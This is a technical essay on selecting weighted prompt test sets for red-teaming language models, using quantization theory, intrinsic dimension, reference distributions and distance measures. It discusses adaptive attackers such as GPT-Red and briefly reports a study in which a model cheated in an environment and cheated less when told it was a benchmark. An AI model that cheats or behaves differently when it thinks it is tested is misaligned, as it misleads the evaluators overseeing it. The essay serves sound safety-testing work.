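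Zador's thesis dealt mainly with the uniform distribution on a cube. Boutoille and Pagès credit James Bucklew and Gary Wise with the first rigorous proof for distributions confined to a bounded region, which would include embeddings of length 1. Their work had a gap for unbounded distributions, where they used a compander, a method that stretches space, applies a uniform quantizer and undoes the stretching. According to Aydin, Allen Gersho had already remarked in 1979 that this method fails in two or more dimensions for almost every distribution that arises in practice. Graf and Luschgy closed the gap with Pierce's lemma.

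### How many dimensions do prompts have?

A finite pool has no density because all its mass sits on separate points. The integral in the theorem is therefore zero, so the theorem shows only that the error eventually falls faster than $n^{-1/d}$. The theorem is more informative about the distribution from which the pool was sampled.

That distribution probably doesn't fill the embedding space either. An embedding may have 4,096 coordinates, but if the prompts lie on a curved surface with 20 independent directions, the rate depends on the 20. Aydin proves this version of Zador's theorem, with the dimension of the surface in place of *d*. This settles a conjecture by Graf and Luschgy under an added condition on the tails and thin parts of the distribution. The result allows points off the surface, but using them doesn't improve the rate. This suits red teaming, where the selected points must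 be real prompts.

In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) estimated this number, the intrinsic dimension, for 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia. They used the TwoNN estimator, which divides each text's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to its nearest. For evenly spread points in *d* dimensions, this ratio exceeds *x* with probability $x^{-d}$, so its median is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in thirty.

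For embedding models that take a task instruction or prefix, the estimated dimension ranged from about 11 to 81, though most of the embeddings had between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates. The instruction made a large difference, with SFR-Embedding-2 averaging 16 when instructed for clustering and 81 when instructed for search queries. Halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many prompts at 11 dimensions and over $10^{24}$ times as many at 81.

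A tester could get a much smaller error from the same number of prompts by choosing the clustering instruction. But the dimension may be lower only because the embedding omits some differences between texts, and some of those might affect whether a target fails.

These figures are for encyclopedia text. A pool of attacks on a few hundred requests could have a lower dimension, but near-copies make it harder to measure. If every prompt has one near-copy, its nearest neighbor is extremely close, so the ratio is huge and the estimate drops toward zero. If every prompt has many near-copies, TwoNN measures how the rewordings of a request differ from each other, not how the requests differ. Estimates can also be too high. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) traces inflated estimates to a group of unusually short vectors among those a language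 model stores for its vocabulary.

Intrinsic dimension can also refer to a single text. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) treats the vectors for a text's successive words or word pieces as a cloud of points, and reports dimensions of roughly 5 to 15. These figures describe variation within one text, so a tester can't use them to decide how many prompts to select. The results also suggest that a flat space would need about 60 dimensions to hold a cloud whose local dimension is about 10. Methods that look for flat subspaces, such as principal component analysis, can therefore greatly overstate the dimension of a curved set.

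For choosing *n*, the most relevant measurement is the quantization error itself. Zador defined a quantization dimension as the limit of $\log n / (-\log e_{r,n})$. In practice, a tester can select *n* prompts and then 2*n*, measure both errors on prompts that played no part in the selection, and compute

$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log(e_{r,n} / e_{r,2n})}$$

If going from 250 to 500 prompts lowers the error by 5%, the effective dimension is about 13.5. Measuring the error on prompts outside the pool matters, because the error on the pool itself falls to zero as *n* approaches the pool's size.

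### Where the points go

The second step of the proof also shows where an optimal set puts its points. For large *n*, their density is proportional to $h^{d/(d+r)}$. The exponent is less than 1, so the selected prompts are more evenly spread than *P*. Dense regions get more points than sparse ones, but their share of the points is smaller than their share of the probability.

How much more evenly the points are spread depends on the dimension. Suppose two regions are the same size, one is 10,000 times as dense as the other, and *r* = 1. In one dimension the exponent is 1/2, so the denser region gets 100 times as many points. In ten dimensions the exponent is 10/11, and the ratio is about 4,300. If a tester divides 500 prompts between the two regions, the sparse region gets about five prompts in the one-dimensional case. In the ten-dimensional case its share is about a ninth of a prompt, so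 it will probably get none. Random draws from *P* would give it a twentieth of a prompt on average.

In high dimensions, the points of an optimal set are therefore distributed almost like *P*, because adding points to a region barely shortens the distances there. In one dimension, doubling the number of points in a dense region halves the distances, so it soon makes sense to put the next point elsewhere. In ten dimensions, doubling the number shortens the distances by only 7%, so another point in the dense region is still almost as useful as before.

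A larger *r* puts somewhat more prompts in sparse regions, because it gives long distances more weight. With *r* = 2, the ratio in ten dimensions falls from about 4,300 to about 2,200. But a tester who wants prompts from rare regions is better off changing *P* or the criterion.

The cell weights become more equal as the dimension rises. Graf and colleagues argue that a cell's probability should be close to a constant times $h^{r/(d+r)}/n$. They prove upper and lower bounds of this form for a large class of distributions, but the exact statement is still a conjecture. In the example with *r* = 1, cells in the dense region would have 100 times the weight of cells in the sparse one when *d* = 1, but only 2.3 times when *d* = 10. So the restriction to equal weights, which greatly increased the error in the pool of ten prompts, should matter much less for a smooth *P* in high dimensions. Graf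 and colleagues also prove that, in the parts of the distribution their results cover, all cells contribute equally to the total error, up to constant factors.

### How much better than random?

If an optimal set is distributed almost like *P*, a random sample from *P* might do nearly as well. We can calculate the difference when *P* is uniform.

Let *P* be uniform on a region of volume 1, and write $\omega_d$ for the volume of the unit ball in *d* dimensions. By the argument at the start of this section, no set of *n* points can have an error below

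$$e_r^r \ge \frac{d}{d+r}\,(n\omega_d)^{-r/d}$$

Now draw the *n* points at random. A given prompt has no selected prompt within distance *t* if all *n* draws miss the ball of radius *t* around it. Ignoring the edges of the region, this has probability $(1-\omega_d t^d)^n$, which for large *n* is close to $\exp(-n\omega_d t^d)$. The average of the *r*-th power of a distance is the integral of $r\,t^{r-1}$ times the probability that the distance exceeds *t*, so

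$$e_r^r \approx r\int_0^\infty t^{r-1} e^{-n\omega_d t^d}\,dt = \Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac{r}{d}\right)(n\omega_d)^{-r/d}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Dividing the random result by the lower bound gives $\Gamma(2+r/d)$. The optimal error lies between the two, so an optimal set can reduce $e_r^r$ by at most this factor compared with a random set. With *r* = 1, the factor is 2 in one dimension, 1.33 in two and 1.05 in ten.

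When *d* is high, an advantage of 5% or less in error still corresponds to a large difference in the number of prompts. To match the lower bound, a random sample needs at most $\Gamma(2+r/d)^{d/r}$ times as many prompts. With *r* = 1, that factor is 2 in one dimension, 1.58 in ten, and close to 1.53 in very high dimensions. Saving up to a third of the prompts is useful if people have to judge every response, but a random sample needs neither an embedding nor a smooth target.

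If *P* is not uniform, the same ratio holds when the tester draws prompts at random from the density proportional to $h^{d/(d+r)}$ instead of from *P*, as long as the resulting averages are finite.

### Before the limit

This comparison ignores the edges of the region, but in high dimensions most of the volume is near the edge. In a unit ball, 65% of the volume lies within 0.1 of the surface when *d* = 10, and 96% when *d* = 30. The limit only describes sets of points so dense that almost every draw is much closer to its nearest point than to the edge.

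Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026), in *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, point out that this requires $n^{1/d}$ to be large, which takes an enormous number of points in high dimensions. For 500 prompts, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.86 at *d* = 10 and 1.23 at *d* = 30. They study random quantizers, which are sets of *n* points drawn independently from a distribution, and look for the best such distribution when *P* is spherically symmetric.

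For moderate *n*, the best distribution to draw random points from is often not *P*. If *P* is uniform in a ball and *r* = 2, the best distribution lies on the surface of a single smaller sphere until *n* reaches about $2^{d+1}$, which is about 2,000 points at *d* = 10 and two billion at *d* = 30. For larger *n*, it spreads over several concentric spheres and slowly comes to resemble *P*.

In a computed eight-dimensional example, the best distribution for drawing random points used two spheres for 1,000 points and four for 100,000. Efficiency here means the mean squared distance of the best random quantizer divided by that of the quantizer being compared. Drawing from *P* itself had an efficiency of 0.9296 for 1,000 points and 0.9631 for 100,000, which makes it about 4% and 2% worse in units of distance. For a normal distribution in ten dimensions with *r* = 5 and 1,000 points, the distribution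 recommended by Zador's theorem had an efficiency of only 0.7828. That figure compares fifth powers of distance, so the difference in $e_5$ is only about 5%. All these comparisons are with the best random quantizer, and an optimal set could be better still.

Random points can also give a smaller error than a regular arrangement. For *P* uniform on a sphere, Pronzato and Zhigljavsky compared the $2^d$ corners of a cube, scaled to the best size, with the same number of random points on a well-chosen sphere. The random points had the smaller error in seven or more dimensions. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky also proved that the variation in error between random sets vanishes as *n* grows, and 100 simulated sets in 20 dimensions had nearly identical errors.

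The results for very high dimensions are more discouraging. Suppose almost all of *P* lies close to a sphere of radius 1, as it does for many symmetric distributions when *d* is large. If *n* grows like $\lambda^d$ for some $\lambda > 1$, the error of the best points on a single sphere approaches $1/\lambda$. If *n* grows more slowly than any such power, the error approaches 1, the same as for one point at the center. Random draws from *P* do worse, with an error approaching $\sqrt{2}$, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

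If all embeddings have length 1, though, no prompt lies at the center or on the smaller spheres, so a tester can't select those points. If prompts were also spread evenly over a high-dimensional unit sphere, a new draw would be almost perpendicular to every prompt in any small selection. Every such selection would have an error near $\sqrt{2}$, so choosing the prompts carefully would be a waste of effort.

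### Pools full of near-copies

Real pools of attacks contain clusters of near-copies separated by large gaps, so a uniform density is a poor model for them.

One run of Tava's experiment had 384 attacks on each of 96 requests. For simplicity, we assume that two attacks on the same request are always 0.1 apart and attacks on different requests are 1 apart. A tester who selects one attack per request, 96 in all, gets a mean distance of 0.1. A random sample of 96 misses about 35 of the requests, so its mean distance is about 0.43, or about four times as large. The uniform model allowed a difference of 5% in ten dimensions. A random sample would need about 440 attacks to miss only one request on average. Both sets of 96 contain far too few points for the limit in Zador's theorem to apply.

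The distances are made up, and attacks on the same request may differ more than this, particularly if the attacker uses several strategies. If the pool's requests are labeled, a quota of one attack per request would give the same result without measuring distances. Selection by distance is more useful when nobody has labeled the clumps, or when the important ones, such as attack strategies, each span several labels. It also depends on an embedding that places near-copies close together and different attacks far apart.

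The advantage over random sampling shrinks once every clump has a selected prompt. After that, more prompts only subdivide the clumps, and the error falls at the slow rate set by the dimension within them. A tester can look for this point by plotting the error on held-out prompts against *n*, for both selected and random sets. If the curve for selected sets drops steeply and then flattens, the bend is a reasonable place to stop. If the two curves stay within a few percent of each other from the start, the pool behaves more like the uniform case, and a random sample will do nearly as well.

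## Choosing the reference distribution

The results so far take *P* as given, but a tester has to choose it, and the choice limits which failures the test set can reveal. The quantization error is an average over *P*, so a region with zero probability contributes nothing to it. A selected prompt in such a region can lower the error only if it is the nearest selected prompt to some prompts outside the region. Choosing an optimal set therefore never means adding a prompt to cover a type that has zero probability under *P*, however dangerous that type is. A type with low probability gets only a small share of the prompts, since in high dimensions an optimal set spreads its points almost in proportion to *P*.

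### Four sources of prompts

The obvious candidates for *P* are logs of ordinary use, archives of past attacks, the output of an attack generator, and a harm taxonomy with equal weight on each category. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots with several kinds of pool: datasets of everyday conversation with 63,000 to 116,000 lines each, an archive of 63,000 lines from adversarial conversations, and a million lines that a language model wrote.

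Usage logs are a good reference distribution for estimating how often users will encounter a failure. If every logged prompt has the same probability, the weighted failure rate on the test set estimates the failure rate in past traffic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small beta test, in the hope that past queries resemble future ones. Logs also help testers find unnecessary refusals, because most logged requests are harmless.

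But a small test set drawn from logs misses almost all rare types of prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a type of prompt with a probability of one in a million arrives a thousand times daily. A random sample of 500 prompts has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one, and an optimal set of 500 is also unlikely to include one.

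An archive of past attacks is a good source of training examples and of regression tests, which check whether old failures have come back. If *P* gives each attack in the archive equal probability, it reflects what people chose to submit. When the archive comes from a contest and thousands of contestants copied the same trick, that trick gets a large share of *P*. A quantizer needs only a few prompts to represent the copies, but their cells get large weights, so the weighted failure rate depends on how popular each trick was in the contest. That rate is a poor estimate of how often real attackers will succeed, and the archive contains no attacks invented after it closed.

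A generator is better for discovery because it can keep writing new prompts indefinitely. It can also supply training data. *P* is then the distribution of prompts the generator writes. Jones and colleagues wrote an instruction for each of 19 dangerous substances and had a model write 100,000 queries from each instruction. The failure rate over such a *P* is well defined, but it may change if someone rewords the instruction, and real users' prompts don't follow *P*.

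It is harder to see which strategies a generator leaves out. A generator can produce varied wordings of only a few strategies, as the PIPETTE study found. Selection can't add a strategy that the generator never uses. In preliminary runs at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Filtering can narrow *P* further. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) keeps a generated prompt only if a small stand-in for the target gives a harmful answer five times out of five. This saves expensive runs of the real target, but it excludes attacks that work only on the real target.

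Weighting each category of a harm taxonomy equally keeps common harms from crowding out rare ones, so it also suits discovery. Hu and colleagues use the 14 categories of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, in eight languages, which gives 112 combinations of category and language. They count a combination as covered if the attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 500 prompts has room for four or five per combination.

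The taxonomy determines only the total probability of each category. The prompts within a category still have to come from logs, an archive or a generator, and weighting the categories equally can't add kinds of prompts that the source lacks. A taxonomy of harms also sorts prompts by topic, so a test set can cover all 14 categories while using only one attack strategy.

Nor do equal probabilities lead to equal numbers of selected prompts. Suppose category *k* has probability $p_k$, and its mean distance with *m* points is about $c_k m^{-1/d}$. The division of points that minimizes the total error is then

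$$n_k \propto (p_k c_k)^{d/(d+1)}$$

by the same reasoning that gave the point density. If the prompts in one category are twice as far apart as in another, $c_k$ is twice as large, and in ten dimensions the category gets 1.9 times as many points. A tester who wants the same number from each category should run the selection separately in each.

The weighted failure rate over a taxonomy is the plain average of the category rates, so it depends on how the categories are drawn. A target that fails on 14% of prompts in one of 14 categories, and never elsewhere, has a rate of 1%. Splitting that category in two raises the rate to 1.9%.

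No single source suits all three jobs, and Hu and colleagues make a similar point about their own attacker. They would favor coverage of categories for finding risks, varied topics for safety training, and similarity to real user prompts for estimating how often a deployed product will misbehave. With a fixed computing budget, improving one often makes another worse. For example, an attacker can cover more categories by relying on a few strategies that work well, but its prompts then become less varied.

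### The case against a fixed distribution

All these candidates assume that the inputs that matter later will resemble the *P* the tester chose. But attackers choose their inputs after seeing the defense, and patching the target changes which inputs work, as does publishing the test set or training on it. A test set that represents a fixed *P* will therefore come to misrepresent the attacks the target faces. OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, provides detailed evidence of this, because Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and its defenders against each other.

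There is strong evidence that attackers adapt to their target. GPT-Red can try an attack on the target, read the response and revise the attack before submitting it. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. If attackers tailor their attacks, the distribution of attacks depends on *f*, the target's failure function, so a tester can't know that distribution before knowing the target.

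Old attacks still have some value. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and the attack it developed in a simulation worked on the real system. Some attackers also copy published attacks, and a fixed archive represents these attackers reasonably well.

When a tester estimates failures in ordinary use, a patch changes *f* but not *P*, so rerunning the same prompts gives the new rate. Under attack, a patch can also change *P*, because attackers adapt. During training, GPT-Red moved on to new strategies as the defender learned to resist old ones, and its attacks became more complex. On one class of attack, the share that the target resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, so prompts that would reveal a great deal about GPT-5.1 would reveal very little about GPT-5.6.

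A newer model can therefore resist every attack in an archive and still be vulnerable to new ones. After Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading error, their results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack in the dataset from the 2025 competition. GPT-Red's new attacks for the same scenarios still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. That figure probably overstates the risk from real attackers, since the test left out OpenAI's protections around the model. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

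If training on the test prompts teaches the target to refuse each selected prompt but not the prompts around it, every $f(x_i)$ is zero, and the weighted estimate is zero whatever the true rate. This is close to the worst case for the rate bound. Hu and colleagues warn that better refusals on a fixed list may be due to memorization.

Training can also generalize. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the domain of agentic coding. The share of attacks the model resisted rose above 50% on all these tests and reached 89% on the best. So the model hadn't merely memorized its training prompts, but its results on them would still have poorly predicted its failure rate on other prompts. Keeping the test set private prevents this problem, although it doesn't stop attackers from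 adapting to the target.

A target that can tell tests from real use has two failure functions, $f_{\text{test}}$ and $f_{\text{use}}$. In 96% of runs in the testing for the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't mean that the model behaves differently when tested, but a small experiment suggests that some models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

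The result is tentative and comes from one environment. But if such gaps are common, no choice of prompts can remove them. Even a test set with zero quantization error would measure the average of $f_{\text{test}}$ instead of the average of $f_{\text{use}}$ that the tester wants.

### Bounding the shift

If the target will face a distribution *Q* instead of *P*, the old test set still gives some guarantee. Moving a prompt over a distance *s* changes its failure probability by at most *Ls*, so the failure rates over *P* and *Q* differ by at most $L\,W_1(P,Q)$. Adding the earlier bound on the test set's error gives

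$$\left| \int f\,dQ - \sum_{i=1}^n w_i f(x_i) \right| \le L\,\big(W_1(P,Q) + e_1(\Gamma,P)\big)$$

The shift term can be small for ordinary use. If 1% of traffic moves a distance of 0.2, then $W_1$ is at most 0.002, and with *L* = 2 the failure rate changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. Because failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of traffic can't change the overall rate by more than one percentage point, however far it moves. This second bound doesn't involve *L* and is better for larger moves.

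These bounds are much less useful against an attacker. Someone who has found one prompt *z* that works can send it every time, so *Q* has all its mass at *z*, and $W_1(P,Q)$ is the average distance from *z* to a prompt drawn from *P*. If that distance is at least one half and *L* = 2, the bound allows the target to always fail on *z* and never fail on prompts drawn from *P*.

To get a useful bound, the tester needs a reason the attacker must stay near *P*. Limiting the attacker's access isn't enough. GPT-Red could change only one tool response or a few files in each task, but it faced few restrictions on what it wrote there. A filter that rejects inputs far from known traffic would limit the shift directly, but it would also reject unusual requests from legitimate users, and attackers could still look for failures among the inputs it accepts.

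When the shift has already happened and the tester has a sample of the new traffic, the estimate can improve without any new runs of the target. The tester counts how much of *Q* falls in each cell and uses these shares as the weights:

$$\left| \int f\,dQ - \sum_{i=1}^n Q(C_i)\, f(x_i) \right| \le L\, e_1(\Gamma,Q)$$

This bound is never worse than the previous one. Moving a prompt a distance *s* changes its distance to the nearest selected prompt by at most *s*, so $e_1(\Gamma,Q)$ is at most $W_1(P,Q) + e_1(\Gamma,P)$.

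The improvement can be large. In the pool of ten prompts, the seven rewordings made up 70% of *P*, and the target failed only on them. Suppose they make up 20% of next month's traffic, with the rest split evenly among the three unrelated prompts. $W_1(P,Q)$ is then almost 1, because half of the mass has to move a long way. But every prompt still lies close to a selected one, so $e_1(\Gamma,Q)$ is only 0.003. The estimated failure rate is 70% with the old weights and 20%, the correct value, with the new ones.

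New weights therefore correct for changes in how common the old types of prompt are, but not for new types far from every test prompt or for changes in *f* caused by a patch. After a patch, the tester has to run the target again.

### Giving rare inputs more weight

A tester who doesn't want to miss rare prompts can mix *P* with a broader distribution *U*, such as a generator's output spread over a harm taxonomy. Put a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability on *U* and the rest on *P*, and call the mixture *M*. The mean distance over the mixture is

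$$e_1(\Gamma,M) = (1-\varepsilon)\,e_1(\Gamma,P) + \varepsilon\, e_1(\Gamma,U)$$

so a set with a small error for *M* can't have a large error for either part unless that part has a small share. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, each part's error is at most twice the mixture's.

Dividing the prompts between the two parts lengthens the distances only slightly in high dimensions. With an equal split in ten dimensions, the increase is about 7% if Zador's limit applies. The increase is larger for a pool of tight clumps, because many of them may end up without a selected prompt.

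Hu and colleagues mix at the level of single words instead. Each time the attacker chooses the next word or word piece, they combine its probabilities with those of a model trained on real user prompts:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{user}}$$

Raising $\alpha$ makes the prompts more like real ones but less successful as attacks. Each prompt blends the two sources, whereas a mixture of two pools contains some attacks and some ordinary requests. The method may therefore produce attacks that an ordinary user could plausibly have written, but it doesn't preserve the frequencies of either source.

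If the test set includes more rare prompts than *P* would justify, the weights have to correct for the excess. Suppose a type of prompt has probability 0.0001 under *P*. A random sample of 500 prompts misses it 95% of the time. The tester instead draws 100 prompts from the rare type and 400 from everything else, and the target fails on half of the rare prompts and none of the others. The unweighted failure rate is 10%. Giving the rare type its true weight of 0.0001 lowers the estimate to 0.005%. The tester has also found 50 failures that a random sample would probably have missed. However, the estimate for everything else rests on 400 prompts instead of 500, which raises its standard error by 12%.

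Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, the tester draws from a density *g* instead of the density *h* of *P*, and multiplies each result by the ratio $h(x)/g(x)$. The density *g* has to be positive wherever *h* is, or the estimate omits part of *P*. It also shouldn't be too small anywhere important. If *g* gives 1% of the draws to a type of prompt that makes up half of *P*, five prompts out of 500 determine half of the estimate.

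In *Quantizing rare random maps*, Sire, Le Riche and colleagues (2022) combined importance sampling with quantization to summarize the risk of coastal flooding near La Rochelle in France with five maps, each with its probability. The map with no water has a probability of 97%, so sampling storms at their natural frequency would produce very few floods. They therefore drew the sea conditions evenly over their range and weighted each resulting map by the ratio of the conditions' natural density to their sampling density. Because simulating one flood can take hours, they used 1,300 simulations to build a fast statistical model, then used it to predict a million more maps for choosing the five. With ten million predicted maps, importance sampling added an error of less than 1% to each of the five probabilities, while the fast model added a typical error of about 2.5%.

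The method carries over to prompts only in part. Sire and colleagues drew samples from a broad distribution but weighted them so that the five maps minimized the error for *P* itself. Four of the five still show floods, because dry maps are all alike and one point represents them with almost no error. Harmless prompts vary widely, so even with perfect sampling, an optimal set for *P* would use most of its points to distinguish between kinds of harmless prompts, such as recipes and tax questions.

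To cover rare prompts, the tester should select prompts for the broad distribution and use *P* only for the weights. This still gives a valid estimate of the failure rate over *P*, because the cell weights $P(C_i)$ are the best weights for any set of points, as we saw earlier. The estimate may have a larger error than one from a set of the same size selected for *P*.

Sire and colleagues also knew both densities, since they had a probability distribution for each feature of a storm. Testers rarely know the density of prompts, but they can count how many logged prompts fall in each cell. If a random sample of a million logged prompts has none in a rare cell, the cell's weight is below three in a million with 95% confidence. The estimate for *P* then hardly depends on that cell, although a failure there may still be worth fixing.

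To decide which prompts to weight more heavily, a tester needs some prior idea of which ones are dangerous. A classifier that scores how offensive each prompt looks can offer a guide without running the target. On four pools of prompts, Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.46 between the offensiveness of a prompt and that of the chatbot's response. Correlations of this size are enough for the scores to improve on random draws, but a tester who relied on the scores alone would miss failures on innocent-looking prompts.

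Jones and colleagues instead keep *P* fixed and forecast rare failures by extrapolating from a random sample of queries drawn from it. For each query in the sample, they measure the failure probability *p*, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer. They then convert *p* to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which increases with *p*. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score is roughly linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, to forecast the highest failure probability among *n* queries.

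Misuse forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models in that experiment, the figure was 72%. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A quantized test set can't simply replace the random sample in such a forecast. In a random sample of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores represent roughly the top 1% of *P*. Ten prompts from a quantized set may represent cells of any size, and an optimal set tends to leave out the odd prompts at the edges, where the highest scores may be. A tester who wants a forecast should set aside a random sample for it. The forecast also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't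 adapt and leave the effect of a changing distribution to later work.

### Selecting again as inputs change

Since no fixed *P* stays right, a tester can treat it as moving and select again from time to time. Let $P_t$ be the distribution *t* months after the selection, and suppose it drifts by at most *v* per month in Wasserstein distance. The old test set, with its old weights, then has an error of at most

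$$L\,\big(vt + e_1(\Gamma,P_0)\big)$$

If $e_1$ was 0.3 at the start and $v$ is 0.02, drift takes 15 months to double the bound, so reselecting the prompts every month would achieve little. With a starting $e_1$ of 0.02, the bound doubles in one month.

The tester can monitor the drift by measuring the average distance from recent prompts to the nearest selected one. This requires only embeddings, without running the target. But a new attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic and lies at distance 1 raises the average by only about 0.001, so it also helps to have someone read the recent prompts farthest from the test set.

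Changing the test set makes it harder to compare versions of a model, because the failure rate may change with the prompts even if the model hasn't improved. Running the previous version on the new set separates the two effects. Keeping the old prompts and adding new ones also preserves the comparison, but makes the list longer.

Regular re-selection works when use changes slowly or attacks spread over weeks. GPT-Red revises its attacks within a single session, which is faster than any practical schedule. Against such attackers, the tester has to generate new attacks for each model version, as Wallace and colleagues did when they ran GPT-Red separately against successive OpenAI models. The results are somewhat less comparable because each model faces different prompts, but every model faces the same attacker with similar access.

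Lee and colleagues built a smaller version of the same idea. After each batch of tests, they fit a statistical model to the results and use it to choose prompts that are likely to cause failures and that differ from those that already have. One variant also replaces words in the prompts, so the search can go beyond the original pool. Against one chatbot, with a limit of 20,000 queries, it found more than three times as many failures as the methods they compared it with. Because the search moves toward prompts that fail, its share of failures does not estimate the failure rate under any *P* chosen beforehand.

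## Choosing the distance between prompts

The rate bound and the covering guarantee hold for any distance the tester supplies, but they are useful only if that distance is related to how the target fails. Ideally, two prompts would be close when they make the target fail for the same reason. One way to define "the same reason" is that a narrow patch that stops one prompt from working also stops the other.

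The shared reason is often the attack strategy, the way a prompt gets the target to misbehave. A request about weapons and a request about fraud should be close if the same strategy works on both, while two requests about fraud should be far apart if they use different strategies. The reason can also be a topic or language that safety training neglected, so a good distance can't ignore these entirely. General text embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording, so they tend to place the two fraud requests close together and the weapons request far from both.

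### What embedding distance measures

Most work on embeddings uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{|x|\,|y|}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. If both vectors have length 1, then $|x-y|^2 = 2\,d_{\cos}(x,y)$. Cosine distance and straight-line distance therefore rank a prompt's neighbors in the same order, and minimizing the mean cosine distance is the same as minimizing $e_2$. But the values can be very different. For example, a cosine distance of 0.02 is a straight-line distance of 0.2.

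Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps have cosine distances of 0.29 each, but the direct step has a distance of 1. The bound for a shift in *P* relies on the triangle inequality, so a tester who wants to use the bound needs the straight-line distance.

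Tava measured the variety of an attacker's output by the mean cosine distance between the attacks it wrote for one request. In each of the three training runs, this distance fell from between 0.22 and 0.24 to about 0.14. In two of the runs the attacks also roughly doubled in length, which can change embeddings by itself. But in the third run the attacks grew by only 16% and the distance still fell by 40%, so length is probably not the main cause. It is less clear whether the attacker lost strategies. Tava assigned each attack to the family whose description was nearest in embedding space, so any faults in the embedding also affect the family labels, and it did not measure how many human strategies the attacks covered in these runs.

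There are good reasons to doubt that embedding distance can answer that question. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that attacks with varied words or embeddings don't necessarily vary in style or in the kind of harm they cause. In the routing study described earlier, over 95% of a prompt's nearest neighbors came from the same family of benchmark questions, which also suggests that embeddings are best at detecting a text's topic.

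Suppose a pool covers 20 topics with 100 prompts each. In every topic, 96 prompts use one common strategy, and the other four each use a different rare strategy, with the same four rare strategies in every topic. A tester selects 20 prompts with an embedding that separates the topics well but carries no information about strategy. The selection will contain one prompt per topic, but chance will determine which strategies it includes. Each rare strategy has an 18% chance of appearing, about the same as in a random sample of 20.

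If the embedding carries a little information about strategy, the selected prompts can be worse than a random sample. The natural choice for each topic is its medoid, the prompt with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. With 96 similar prompts in every group, the medoid always uses the common strategy, so the tester gets the same strategy 20 times. A distance that separated strategies and ignored topics would cover all five strategies with five prompts.

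### Distances between words and actions

A common alternative to embeddings is to count shared words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a score of this kind as its main diversity measure, to stay comparable with earlier work on automated red teaming. The score is one minus the average word overlap between prompts, so an attacker can raise it with synonyms. In *RedTopic* (2025), neither word diversity nor embedding diversity correlated much with the attack success rate. This fits the idea that attackers can vary their wording freely without changing what makes an attack work, though both measures may still be useful for coverage.

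Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. It has the same weakness as word overlap when applied to letters or words. It is more promising for AI agents, because a tester can compare the sequences of actions an agent takes instead of the text it reads.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used edit distance this way in *A Matter of TASTE* to build a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They described each task by its tool sequence, the ordered list of software tools that a correct solution calls. For each of three domains, they generated 2,000 candidate sequences, divided them into 50 or 114 groups and kept the medoid of each. The selection problem is the same as in red teaming, although the tasks were not attacks.

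Keren and colleagues first used plain edit distance, in which every change adds 1, and found that the groups mixed sequences that differed in important ways. They then made the distance for a substitution depend on the two tools. Swapping tools with a similar function adds 0.33. Swapping other tools of the same general type, meaning that both read data or both change it, adds 0.66. All other substitutions add 1, as do insertions and deletions.

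For example, a task might look up a customer, search for direct flights and book one. Searching for one-stop flights instead changes one step, and so does replacing the booking with a cancellation. Plain edit distance counts these changes equally. The weighted version adds 0.33 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so the original task is closer to the one that books a one-stop flight than to the one that cancels.

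In the airline examples, the neighbors of each medoid shared its purpose under the weighted distance but diverged from it under the plain one. Keren and colleagues compared only a few clusters, by eye, and chose the weights by hand. The distance also depends on naming conventions, because two tools count as similar if their names begin with the same word.

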